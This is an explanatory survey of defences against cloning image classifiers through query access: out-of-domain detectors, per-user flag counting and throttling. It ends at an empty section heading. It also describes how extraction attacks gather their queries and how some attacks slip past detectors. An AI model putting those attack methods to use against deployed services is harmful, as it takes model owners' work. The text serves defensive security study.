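# Detecting out-of-domain queries and throttling users to stop the cloning of neural networks

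## What is cloning, and why might its queries give it away?

Model extraction, or cloning, means training a copy of a machine-learning model on the original's answers to queries. The target is usually a neural network that a company keeps on its own servers and rents out. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how customers send inputs through a programming interface (an API), typically pay per query, and get predictions back. Outsiders never see the network's weights or training data, but if they collect enough of its answers, they have a labelled dataset on which to train their own network.

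A cloner rarely has the kind of data the model was built for, so they usually have to query it with other data. To defend against cloning, the service can measure how far each query is from the data the model was built for, add up these distances for each user, and slow down or cut off users whose total grows too large.

Owners want to prevent cloning because it lets others skip most of the work of building a good classifier, which takes a large collection of images, experts to label them and a fair amount of tuning. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues point out that current law protects models as trade secrets, so an owner has no legal means of protecting a model once it has leaked. Some attackers also use the clone to work out adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong, and then try these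 on the original.

### What an answer gives away

Researchers have studied the cloning of image classifiers more than any other kind of model. Of the 97 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues gathered on copying the behaviour of models, 47 describe attacks on image classifiers, and the rest describe attacks on object detectors, recommender systems, text classifiers and, more recently, large language models.

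A classifier sorts each image into one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a probability for every class, and the owner decides how much of that to show users. A hard label gives only the top class, say "indigo bunting". A soft label gives a probability for each class, perhaps 0.70 for indigo bunting, 0.22 for blue grosbeak, and so on for 200 species.

The attacker sends a batch of images, stores each one with its answer, and so builds up a transfer set. Training on it works much as it would with labels from human experts. For each image the clone produces its own probabilities ŷ, and the training procedure adjusts the clone's weights to reduce the cross-entropy between these and the victim's probabilities y:

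L = −Σₖ yₖ log ŷₖ

where k runs over the classes. With a soft label every class contributes a term, so a single photograph carries information about how the victim weighs all 200 species against one another. With a hard label, yₖ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the others, and every term but one vanishes.

The difference between receiving full probabilities and receiving only hard labels probably matters most when the images have little to do with the task. A bird classifier given a photograph of a ladder will still rank some species first, but that name alone is of little use for training a clone. The smaller probabilities still depend on which shapes and colours the network responds to. Some species may also rarely rank first for generic photographs, so a clone trained only on hard labels would have almost no examples of them.

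Researchers commonly judge a clone by three measures. Accuracy is the share of test images that the clone classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which the clone and victim give the same answer, right or wrong, so a clone that reproduces its victim's mistakes scores higher on fidelity than on accuracy. Transferability is the share of adversarial examples crafted against the clone that also fool the victim. The results below are all accuracies on test images from the victim's domain.

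### Where the queries come from

*DeepTracer* (2025), a paper on watermarks for tracing stolen models, sorts the attacks by the kind of data they send. In the oldest kind, the attacker starts with a few seed images from the victim's own training data. The attacker trains a rough clone on these, uses it to find small changes to which the output is sensitive, and sends the altered images as new queries. *D-ADD* (2025), a proposed defence against cloning, describes the alterations as imperceptible and the clones as much less accurate than those from other attacks, because the method is mainly for tracing the victim's decision boundaries to create adversarial examples. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) adds that these attacks have succeeded only on small datasets.

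The second source is natural images from public collections. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how well a clone could do if its queries were not chosen to suit the victim's task. They trained four victims, one each to recognise 256 categories of everyday objects, 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene, and five grades of diabetic eye disease. The attacker drew 60,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and received soft labels. The clones reached between 82% and 96% of their victims' accuracy.

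The bird classifier is the most informative of the four. Only 1% of its species appear among the ImageNet categories, yet the clone identified 68.0% of the test birds correctly, against 76.5% for the victim. The retina classifier shares no categories with ImageNet, and its clone scored 47.7% against the victim's 58.1%. This copy is weaker, but its score is well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common grades. A second public collection, OpenImages, gave nearly the same results, so Orekondy and colleagues concluded that any large and diverse set of images will work.

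They also tried an adaptive version, in which a learning algorithm chooses images based on the victim's earlier answers. One of its rewards favours images on which the victim is confident, because confidence hints at the victim's training domain. When the pool contained the victim's own training images, this cut the number of queries needed to reach a given accuracy on birds from 60,000 to 10,000. With unrelated pools the gain was mostly marginal. But the algorithm still learned to pick mainly birds and other animals for the bird classifier, and those would presumably be harder to catch with a detector of distant queries than a random draw.

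The paper's test on a real commercial service is weaker evidence than the rest of the paper that unrelated queries can clone a network. The service returned facial attributes and gave nothing useful for pictures without a face, so the attacker had to send photographs of faces. The clone reached 76% to 82% of the service's performance for $30 in query fees. The paper quotes prices of one to two dollars per thousand queries for such services, so $30 would buy roughly 15,000 to 30,000 queries, all of them broadly in-domain.

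The third kind of attack uses no real images. In *ES Attack* (2020), Yuan, Ding and colleagues start with images of random noise, label them by querying the victim, and train a first clone. Adjusting the images to learn more from the victim would require its gradients (the rates at which its outputs change as the input changes). The service does not reveal these, so the attacker uses the clone's gradients instead. The attacker synthesizes new images that the current clone assigns to chosen classes, queries the victim for labels, trains the clone on the results, and repeats the cycle. In their experiments, a fixed set of random images failed to produce a working clone.

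Cloning a model without data takes more queries. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, two well-known data-free attacks, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. The data-free attacks are therefore expensive on a service that charges per query, and they give anyone monitoring the traffic far more queries to examine.

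### The 2019 reproduction

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets experiment to test how serious a threat the attack was. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 from each category. Three of the five victim models performed tasks from the original experiment, one classified traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), and one sorted images into the ten broad animal and vehicle classes of CIFAR-10. Victims and clones both started from a ResNet-34, a standard image network, that had already learned general visual features from public data. In a separate comparison, the attacker used the same method but received only hard labels.

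| Victim's task | Classes | Victim | Clone, main experiment | Clone, soft labels (second comparison) | Clone, hard labels (second comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 256 | 74.6% | 72.2% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 77.2% | 70.9% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retina images | 5 | 71.1% | 53.5% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1% | 94.8% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
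| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 88.2% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

The main experiment by Atli and colleagues largely confirmed the results of Orekondy and colleagues. On Caltech, the clone's accuracy was within 2.5 points of its victim's. The retina clone reached 75% of its victim's accuracy, compared with 82% in the original paper. Atli and colleagues attribute this difference to the victims in the two studies labelling the queries differently.

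The hard-label comparison is harder to interpret because its soft-label clones do not match those of the main experiment (the bird clone, for instance, falls from 70.9% to 54.8%), and the paper does not explain why. The fair comparison is therefore between the last two columns. Without the probabilities, the Caltech clone lost 27 points and the bird clone 37, while the traffic-sign clone lost less than one. The paper relates the damage to the number of classes, which fits the two victim models with the most classes. But it also counts CIFAR-10 among the cases with little or no loss, although its figures show a drop of more than 17 points.

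The results also differ from the original paper's when the victim returns only its top class, known as a hard label. Orekondy and colleagues found that a clone of a 256-class victim then kept 76% to 84% of its accuracy, while Atli's Caltech clone kept about 61%. With scores for the top two classes, the original clone recovered to 91%, and with five, to 96%. Commercial services at the time often returned a short list of top classes with scores, so an owner gains little by trimming answers to such a list. Returning only hard labels is an obstacle to cloning for some tasks, but *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (2025) presents an attack that needs only hard labels and freely available medical images. It queries the victim on some of its images and uses the rest, with labels guessed by its own models, to improve the clone. The remaining images never reach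 the service, so no detector there can score them.

Two further experiments by Atli and colleagues qualify the high figures. The attack worked much less well when the victim was a small network trained from scratch, and the traffic-sign clone reached 54.5% against the victim's 91.5%. Part of the clone's success in the main experiment therefore seems to come from the general visual features that both networks started with. Unrelated images also need to be varied to work as queries. With a large set of near-identical retina photographs, the clones of the other four victims reached only between 3.9% and 41.9%.

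These results are from 2018 and 2019, on classifiers that were modest even by the standards of the time. Researchers still use the Knockoff Nets attack as a benchmark. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) runs it as one of its two standard attacks.

### Why the queries might stand out

The random version of Knockoff Nets sends queries that can easily give the attacker away. A service that identifies bird species will mostly receive pictures of birds, and few honest customers have a reason to send it tens of thousands of pictures of ladders, teapots and fire engines. Atli and colleagues reasoned that an attacker with plenty of unlabelled images and little knowledge of what the service is for will send queries that do not belong to its task. They treated such queries as the distinctive mark of the attack and built a filter to detect them, which judges each query alone.

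Out-of-domain detection relies on the premise that an attacker without the owner's data must query with something else, and that the difference is recognisable. This holds better for some of the three sources of queries than for others. Random public photographs fit it best, at least when the victim has a narrow task. When the task is broad, the boundary blurs. For example, 42% of the Caltech categories also occur in ImageNet, so many of the attacker's "unrelated" pictures are ordinary queries. Synthetic images begin as noise, far from the domain, but Yuan and colleagues claim that theirs come to resemble the victim's training data over successive rounds. If that is right, the early queries would be the easiest to spot. Altered seed images are the owner's own images with changes too small to see, so measuring their distance from the domain does little to reveal them. The premise does not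 hold for an attacker who simply collects pictures from the victim's domain.

Where the premise holds, the defence turns it into a procedure with three steps. A detector first gives each incoming query x a score s(x), low for an ordinary in-domain input and higher for one further away. The service then adds up the scores of each account over a window, which is a set stretch of time or number of queries:

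S = s(x₁) + s(x₂) + … + s(xₙ)

If S passes a threshold, the service restricts the account. It may throttle the account, which means answering more slowly or capping the number of queries, or it may stop answering.

Detectors add up evidence across queries because a single odd query proves very little. People upload the wrong file, or try a bird classifier on a photo of their dog for fun. A cloner needs thousands of queries, though, and over that many, even a small difference in the average score becomes clear. Waiting for enough queries delays detection. *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that two earlier detectors, PRADA and FDINet, must both gather enough queries from individual identities before they can detect anything. Until then, the attacker receives answers like any other customer and keeps them.

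Two rates measure how well such a detector works, and each can be calculated for queries or for users. The detection rate is the share of attack queries, or of attacking users, that the detector flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate queries, or of legitimate users per window, that it flags.

Suppose a service has 104 customers one day. A hundred are honest and send 90 queries each, 9,000 in all. The other four are cloners. Three of them send 300 queries each, and the fourth sends 100, most of them in-domain. A per-query detector flags 900 of the cloners' 1,000 queries and 450 of the 9,000 honest ones, so its detection rate per query is 90% and its false-alarm rate per query is 5%. The service also flags any account with more than 20 flagged queries that day. This rule catches the three heavy cloners but misses the fourth, who had only 15 flagged queries. It also catches two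 honest customers with unusual pictures. The detection rate per user is 75%, and the false-alarm rate is 2% of legitimate users per day.

The same traffic gave a detection rate of 90% or 75% depending on the unit counted, so a rate is ambiguous unless its unit is stated. Papers on per-query detectors often report a true positive rate, which is the detection rate per query, and a true negative rate, which is the share of legitimate queries that are not flagged. A true negative rate of 95% means a false-alarm rate of 5% per query. In the example, that rate flagged 450 queries from honest customers in a day, an average of four or five per customer.

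## How can a service tell that one query is outside its domain?

The service uses the distance score s(x) to flag queries and, later, users. Some detectors compute this score from the classifier that the service already runs. Others use a second model, trained either to recognise out-of-domain inputs or to model in-domain data. Most of these methods come from research on making classifiers safer, for example by preventing a medical model from giving a confident diagnosis for an image unlike any in its training data. They were later applied to preventing cloning.

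Researchers usually compare the scores by the share of out-of-domain queries each one detects when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 5% of in-domain queries. Another common measure, the AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random out-of-domain image gets a higher distance score than a random in-domain image, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

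The last layer of a classifier produces a raw number, or logit, for each class. If the logits for an input x are f₁(x) to f_K(x), the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The simplest distance score uses only the largest of these:

s(x) = 1 − maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed flagging an input when the network's highest class probability is low, after observing that networks tend to be less confident about unfamiliar inputs. When the out-of-domain inputs were photographs of scenes, the method detected them with an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the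 method as a baseline that is not trivial to beat.

Out-of-domain images can also get high probabilities, so the score works only because in-domain images usually get higher ones. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

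Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tried to widen the gap with a method called ODIN. It first divides every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, where a close runner-up lowers the top probability. An ordinary picture of a dog therefore gets a lower score if its logit for "cat" is also high. At T = 1,000 the probabilities are nearly equal, and the largest one depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others. That gap tends to be larger for in-domain images.

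ODIN then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the top probability S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and ε is the size of the change. For small ε, the change raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Liang and colleagues found that this sum is usually larger for in-domain images, so the change widens the gap between their scores and those of out-of-domain images. The final score is 1 − S(x̃; T).

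ODIN raised the detection rate for out-of-domain images from 65.3% to 95.7%, at a 5% false alarm rate, in a test with a CIFAR-10 classifier and out-of-domain images cropped from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The detection rate rose from 17.8% to 55.7% when the domain was CIFAR-100 and the out-of-domain images were whole images shrunk to size. In the hardest test, which used 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes as the domain and the other 20 as out-of-domain images, ODIN caught only 19% to 22% of the latter across three networks, barely more than the plain softmax score did. An attacker whose images resemble the service's own would presumably be about as hard to catch.

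ODIN's best results also depend on tuning that a service may be unable to copy, because it does not know which images a cloner will send. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each out-of-domain collection, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) notes that the original method uses a separate ε for each collection. However, Liang and colleagues report that the choice of tuning images appears to be unimportant, which would make this less of a problem.

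The energy score addresses a different weakness of softmax, which is that it keeps only the differences between logits. Suppose one image gives logits of 10, 5 and 5, and another gives 5, 0 and 0. Both have a top probability of about 0.987, although the first produced much stronger outputs. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits at their original size:

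E(x) = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

With T = 1, the energies of the two images are about −10.01 and −5.01. Training a classifier lowers the energy of its training data, so a higher energy suggests an outsider and E(x) can serve directly as s(x). The two scores are related by

log maxᵢ pᵢ(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ(x)

In-domain images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit, so the two terms partly cancel in the softmax score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photograph of a house number have nearly the same top probability (1.0 and 0.99) but different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

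With the same CIFAR-10 classifier and a 5% false alarm rate, energy detected an average of 67% of out-of-domain inputs across six datasets, compared with 49% for softmax. Softmax still had the higher AUROC on two of the six. *TriScore* (2026), a detector that builds on energy, reports that some classes get larger logits on in-domain data even when the evidence for them is no stronger, which biases the energy score. It corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit before computing the energy.

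### Distance from known examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance inside the network instead. Just before the logits, the network represents each image as a list of numbers called features, h(x). The service computes the average features μ_c of the training images in each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

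s(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 1, a query 10 units from the average is unremarkable in the first feature but extreme in the second, a difference that Euclidean distance would ignore.

On its own, this score did worse than ODIN. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and images of house numbers as the out-of-domain queries, it caught 54.5% of them at a 5% false alarm rate, while ODIN caught 86.6%. Lee and colleagues then added a pixel change like ODIN's, which raised the detection rate to 92.3%. Combining distances from several layers without the pixel change gave 91.5%, and using both gave 96.4%. The best version therefore needs access to the network's inner layers and validation examples to set each layer's weight.

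Wen, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming*, apply the idea to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. They summarise each graph by its number of connections, how tightly its nodes cluster and a few eigenvalues of a matrix derived from its structure. The score is the squared distance from this summary to the nearest of several typical in-domain graphs. The service uses the score to set how much it distorts its answer. They report an AUROC above 91%, a false-alarm rate below 6% per query and a response time about 7% longer.

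In one test, an attacker trained a generator to imitate the structure of in-domain graphs. On a set of molecules, this raised the clone's accuracy only from 60.3% to 61.5%, while the same attack on an undefended model reached 78.1%. This suggests the imitation mostly failed, though clone accuracy only indirectly measures how many queries the score caught.

### Learning from examples of outsiders

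The owner can also collect images from outside the domain and train a detector to tell them apart from the service's own data. The simplest such detector is a binary classifier. Given equal numbers of both kinds, an ideal one would output

p(out | x) = p_out(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where p_in and p_out are the probability densities of the two kinds of image. If an image is equally likely to come from either, the output is ½ and the detector can only guess.

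Outlier exposure, introduced in 2018, builds the same kind of knowledge into the service's own classifier. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, give its training loss as the sum of two parts:

L = mean over in-domain images of ℓ(F(x), y) + γ · mean over outsiders of ℓ′(F(x′), u)

The first term is the usual loss for the correct label y. The second pushes the classifier's output F(x′) on an out-of-domain input x′ towards u, which gives every class the same probability, and γ sets the weight of this term. After training, a low top probability should be a more reliable sign that a query is out of domain.

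Liu and colleagues propose a version that acts on the energy. It penalises in-domain images whose energy is above a limit m_in and outsiders whose energy is below a higher limit m_out:

max(0, E(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x_out))²

In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, outlier exposure detected 91.5% of out-of-domain images at a 5% false-alarm rate, and the energy version detected 96.7%, averaged over the same six collections. Energy had detected 67% without any out-of-domain images in training. For the out-of-domain training images, they used a large and varied set of web images, after removing everything that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

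*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the energy version has the same ideal solution as a plain binary classifier. At the optimum,

E(x) = m_out − p(in | x) · (m_out − m_in)

so the energy falls in a straight line as the probability of being in-domain rises, and both methods rank queries in the same order. Real networks never reach this optimum, so the methods can still differ in practice. But the result suggests that the choice of outsiders matters more than the choice between these two losses, and that an owner who does not want to retrain the service's model may lose little by training a separate filter.

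### A filter tested on cloning queries

Atli and colleagues built such a filter to stop the Knockoff Nets attack. For each of five victim models, they used the victim's training images as in-domain examples and 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 90 from each category, as out-of-domain examples. They tested the filter with the victim's test images as legitimate queries and another 10,000 ImageNet photographs as attack queries. They then repeated the test with 20,000 attack images from OpenImages, a dataset they had not used to train the filter.

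They chose the detector's design by comparing several options on the bird classifier. An 18-layer and a 34-layer network trained from scratch caught 86% and 94% of attack queries, but flagged 17% and 20% of honest ones. They got a better result from ResNet-101, a 101-layer network already trained to classify ImageNet. They froze its weights and replaced its last layer with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. This caught 93% of attack queries and flagged 7% of honest ones. A 152-layer version did no better and ran more slowly. Because the frozen features need to be computed only once, the owner can train the last layer in minutes on an ordinary processor.

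The table gives the results for attack queries from ImageNet. Its last three columns show how many of these queries the untrained scores detected at a false-alarm rate of 5% per query.

| Victim's task | Filter: attack queries caught | Filter: honest queries flagged | Softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina images | 99% | 1% | 5% | 49% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% | 77% | 94% | 89% |
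| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 4% | 33% | 60% | 91% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% | 39% | 43% | 12% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | 63% | 44% | 13% | 11% | 5% |

None of the untrained scores is reliable across tasks. Mahalanobis distance matched the filter on retina images but caught only 12% of the attack queries on birds. Softmax caught 5% on retina images, no better than flagging queries at random. An owner would have trouble choosing a score without first testing them on some out-of-domain queries. The comparison on birds slightly favours the filter because it had a higher false-alarm rate, 7%, but at that rate the untrained scores still caught only 48%, 54% and 19%.

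Every method failed on Caltech. At 5% false alarms, the best untrained score caught 13% of attack queries, and the filter would have flagged nearly half of the service's honest traffic. Atli and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between what the service recognises and what public collections contain. ImageNet has little or no overlap with the retina, traffic-sign and bird tasks, but it covers 42% of the Caltech categories. If an attacker and an honest customer both send photographs of teapots, p_in and p_out are both high for those images, and no detector can tell the two users' queries apart. A detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate only by as much as the two distributions differ. For the filter, the gap between these rates was 98 percentage points on traffic signs, 86 on birds and 19 on Caltech.

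Overlap does not explain the whole failure. When Atli and colleagues allowed the untrained scores the same 44% false-alarm rate on Caltech, softmax and ODIN caught 87% and 88% of the attack, while the filter caught 63%. So the two kinds of image did differ in ways that the filter missed. Its training data may be one reason. The overlapping classes were removed from the in-domain examples but left in the out-of-domain ImageNet examples, so the filter learned to classify teapots as out-of-domain even though Caltech customers may send them. The 44% false-alarm rate would fit this explanation because it is close to the 42% of classes that overlap, but the paper does not break the false alarms down by class.

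The OpenImages test gave almost identical results. On the four narrower tasks, the filter caught 93% to 99% of attack queries at the same false-alarm rates as before. On Caltech, it caught 61% with a false-alarm rate of 41%. These results show that the filter had learned more than the particular photographs in its training set. But OpenImages is also a broad collection of everyday photographs, so this is a fairly easy test of whether the filter can detect unfamiliar attacks.

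The honest queries were even less demanding as a test. They came from the same datasets as the victims' training images, whereas real customers use many different cameras, crops and lighting conditions. CIFAR-10 pictures and the traffic signs also start at 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging them makes them blurrier than typical ImageNet photographs. The filter may have relied partly on this blur, and Atli and colleagues note that many benchmark datasets have recognisable characteristics. A real service would probably see higher false-alarm rates than those in the table.

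### Attacks unlike the training examples

The main objection to trained detectors is that the owner has to guess what an attacker will send. Xie and colleagues argue that a detector trained on one kind of out-of-domain query does poorly when an attacker's queries are very different. They compared outlier exposure with their own detector, which trains only on the service's data.

The detector uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to restore images with missing parts. A mask b hides part of the image x, an encoder compresses what remains, and a decoder produces a complete image x̂ from the result. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ over the service's own images. The network should then restore in-domain images well and others badly, so the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² serves as a distance score.

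This does not work for altered seed images, which the autoencoder restores about as well as honest ones. Xie and colleagues therefore train an auxiliary classifier, which sees restored images and learns to give the same answers as the victim gives for the originals. On honest queries the two classifiers usually agree. On altered images their answers tend to differ. The complete score is

s(x) = α‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − α)‖F_V(x) − F_aux(x̂)‖²

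where F_V is the victim, F_aux is the auxiliary classifier and α sets the balance between the two parts.

The tests used MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, with one attack for each of the three sources of queries. Outlier exposure was trained with Japanese characters as the outsiders for MNIST and Tiny ImageNet as the outsiders for CIFAR-10. A second rival method trains several copies of the victim to disagree on outsiders and uses their disagreement as the score. The table gives each method's AUROC at the smaller of two query budgets.

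| Domain | Attack queries | Outlier exposure | Several models | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Altered seed images | 58.7% | 66.1% | 93.3% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten digits | 91.8% | 86.0% | 99.4% |
| MNIST | Synthetic images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered seed images | 74.5% | 73.6% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 77.4% | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic images | 74.0% | 80.4% | 97.6% |

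The last row supports the objection best. Synthetic queries differ enough from CIFAR-10 for reconstruction to catch most of them, yet a classifier trained on Tiny ImageNet outsiders separated them poorly. The CIFAR-100 row is more ambiguous. Its images have the same size and style as CIFAR-10's, so outlier exposure may have performed poorly because they are close to the domain rather than because they differ from its training outsiders. Reconstruction also performed poorly on them.

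Reconstruction almost perfectly separated MNIST images from attack images taken from another collection of handwritten digits, even though their subject was ordinary for a digit classifier. The detector must therefore be responding to how the images were made, and it would presumably flag an honest customer whose digits look like the attacker's.

The AUROC figures also make the reply to the objection look stronger than it is. When set to catch 95% of attack queries on CIFAR-10, reconstruction wrongly flagged 12.5% of honest queries for the synthetic attack, 44% for CIFAR-100 images and 57% for altered seeds. Outlier exposure wrongly flagged 44%, 61% and 64%, respectively. Reconstruction did better against all three, but its false-alarm rate was close to what a service could tolerate only for the synthetic attack.

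The two experiments do not contradict each other, because Xie and colleagues did not test a separate filter like the one trained on ImageNet. That filter kept its detection rate when the attack switched from one collection of everyday photographs to another. Outlier exposure failed on synthetic pictures, altered seeds, and images very close to the domain. An owner who mainly expects attackers to send random public photographs has good reason to train on some of those photographs.

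*FlowGuard* also avoids outsider examples, by estimating how probable each query is under the distribution of legitimate data. The model learns a rule for gradually turning random noise into realistic images. The rule is a velocity v(z, t), which gives the direction and speed at which an image-sized point z should move at each time t from 0 (noise) to 1 (data). To score a query, the detector starts at the query and follows the rule backwards until it reaches a point z₀ in the noise. The probability density of the query is then

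log p₁(x) = log p₀(z₀) − ∫₀¹ tr(∂v/∂z) dt

Here p₀ is the known density of the noise, and the integral corrects for how much the movement stretches or squeezes the space around the point. The detector blocks a query if log p₁(x) falls below a threshold that the owner sets from legitimate validation data.

*FlowGuard* caught 96.5% of queries from MAZE and 100% from DisGUIDE, another attack that generates its own images, but wrongly flagged 17% of legitimate queries (34 of 200). These figures come from CIFAR-10, although the method is intended to protect systems that detect intrusions in energy networks. Each test used 200 attack queries and 200 legitimate ones, and was run only once.

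All the attack images were synthetic, and the method might do worse on natural photographs. The paper notes that models of this general kind sometimes assign higher probability to images from outside their domain than to their own training data, as when a model trained on CIFAR-10 scores images of house numbers. If a bird service's flow model did the same with photographs of ladders, a check that only required a minimum probability would let them through.

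### What each design requires

The table lists what an owner needs for each score. The owner normally has full access to the model, so the access column matters mainly when a separate company runs the filter or when the service is built on a model licensed from someone else. An owner who returns only hard labels to customers can still use softmax or energy scores internally.

| Score | Outsider examples | Access to the classifier | Extra training | Extra work per query |
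|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | Probabilities | None | Almost none |
| Energy | None | Logits | None | Almost none |
| ODIN | For tuning | Gradients | None | A gradient and a second run |
| Mahalanobis | None for the basic version | Inner features | Class averages and covariance | Distances, plus gradients in the full version |
| Binary filter | Many | None | A separate filter | One run of the filter |
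| Outlier exposure | Many | Full | Retrains the classifier | Almost none |
| Reconstruction | None | Its answers | Autoencoder and auxiliary classifier | One run of each |
| Flow model | None | None | A separate flow model | Many runs of the flow model |

Response time probably matters most for the flow model, which runs its network repeatedly to trace each query back to noise. ODIN roughly triples the computation for a query, since the service must run the classifier, compute a gradient and run the classifier again. A binary filter can be larger than the model it protects. In the experiment by Atli and colleagues, a 101-layer network filtered queries to 34-layer classifiers.

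Retraining the classifier also makes it less accurate for honest customers. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, the victim's accuracy was 80.8% with outlier exposure and 80.4% with several models, against 83.3% with reconstruction, which leaves the victim unchanged. Training took 1,563 seconds with outlier exposure, 2,015 with several models and 170 with reconstruction. The extra training time is needed only once, but the loss of about 2.5 to 3 points in accuracy affects every answer the service gives.

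## How do suspicious queries add up to a verdict on a user?

Cloners are rare, so even a good filter is usually wrong when it flags a query. Suppose a bird-recognition service uses the filter by Atli and colleagues, which flags 93% of out-of-domain queries and 7% of ordinary ones, and one query in 1,000 comes from a cloner. Out of a million queries, the filter flags 930 of the 1,000 from cloners and 69,930 of the 999,000 from everyone else, so only 1.3% of flagged queries come from cloners. If the service refused every flagged query, honest customers would lose 7% of their answers, and a cloner who sent the 60,000 photographs used in the Knockoff Nets attack would still get about 4,200 answers.

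In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2021) judge users rather than single queries, partly because an alarm for every odd query would overwhelm a security team. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* that some honest queries lie further from the training data than attack queries do, so a detector that looks at one query at a time will confuse the two.

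### Counting flags

A run of queries from one account is much stronger evidence. If a share m of a user's queries comes from outside the domain, the filter should on average flag this share of all their queries:

0.93m + 0.07(1 − m) = 0.07 + 0.86m

An honest customer who sends only birds has m = 0 and gets about 7 flags in 100 queries, with a standard deviation of 2.6. A cloner who sends only random photographs has m = 1 and gets about 93. A cloner who sends half birds and half random photographs gets about 50, far more than an honest customer would get by chance. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms the service can accept.

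The service can also use the formula to estimate m from the share of a user's queries that the filter flags. If the filter has flagged 24 of 100 queries, the estimate is (0.24 − 0.07) / 0.86, or about 20%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the flagged share is the same after 1,000 queries, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

Counting each user's flags over many queries makes even a poor filter useful. On Caltech, the filter flagged 63% of attack queries and 44% of honest ones. In 100 queries, a cloner would collect about 63 flags and an honest customer about 44. The standard deviation is about 5 for each, so the expected counts are nearly four standard deviations apart.

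These calculations assume that the filter's mistakes are independent of one another, which is probably untrue for real customers. Suppose that all the false alarms on the bird service came from the 7% of customers whose cameras gave every picture an odd colour. The filter would flag everything these customers sent. The service could not tell them from cloners however many queries it counted, because counting only averages out independent mistakes.

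A per-user detector also has to know which queries belong together, whereas a per-query filter needs no accounts. The filter can act on the first query, and it treats a query the same way whoever sends it, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, assume that every account has its own email address or phone number, and they acknowledge that all per-user detectors are vulnerable to an attacker who spreads queries over many accounts. A malicious employee may also share a company's account with honest colleagues, whose queries then dilute the evidence.

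Counting flagged queries uses only one yes-or-no judgement per query. Between 2018 and 2025, researchers proposed four detectors that use more of the information in a series of queries.

### Distances among a user's own queries

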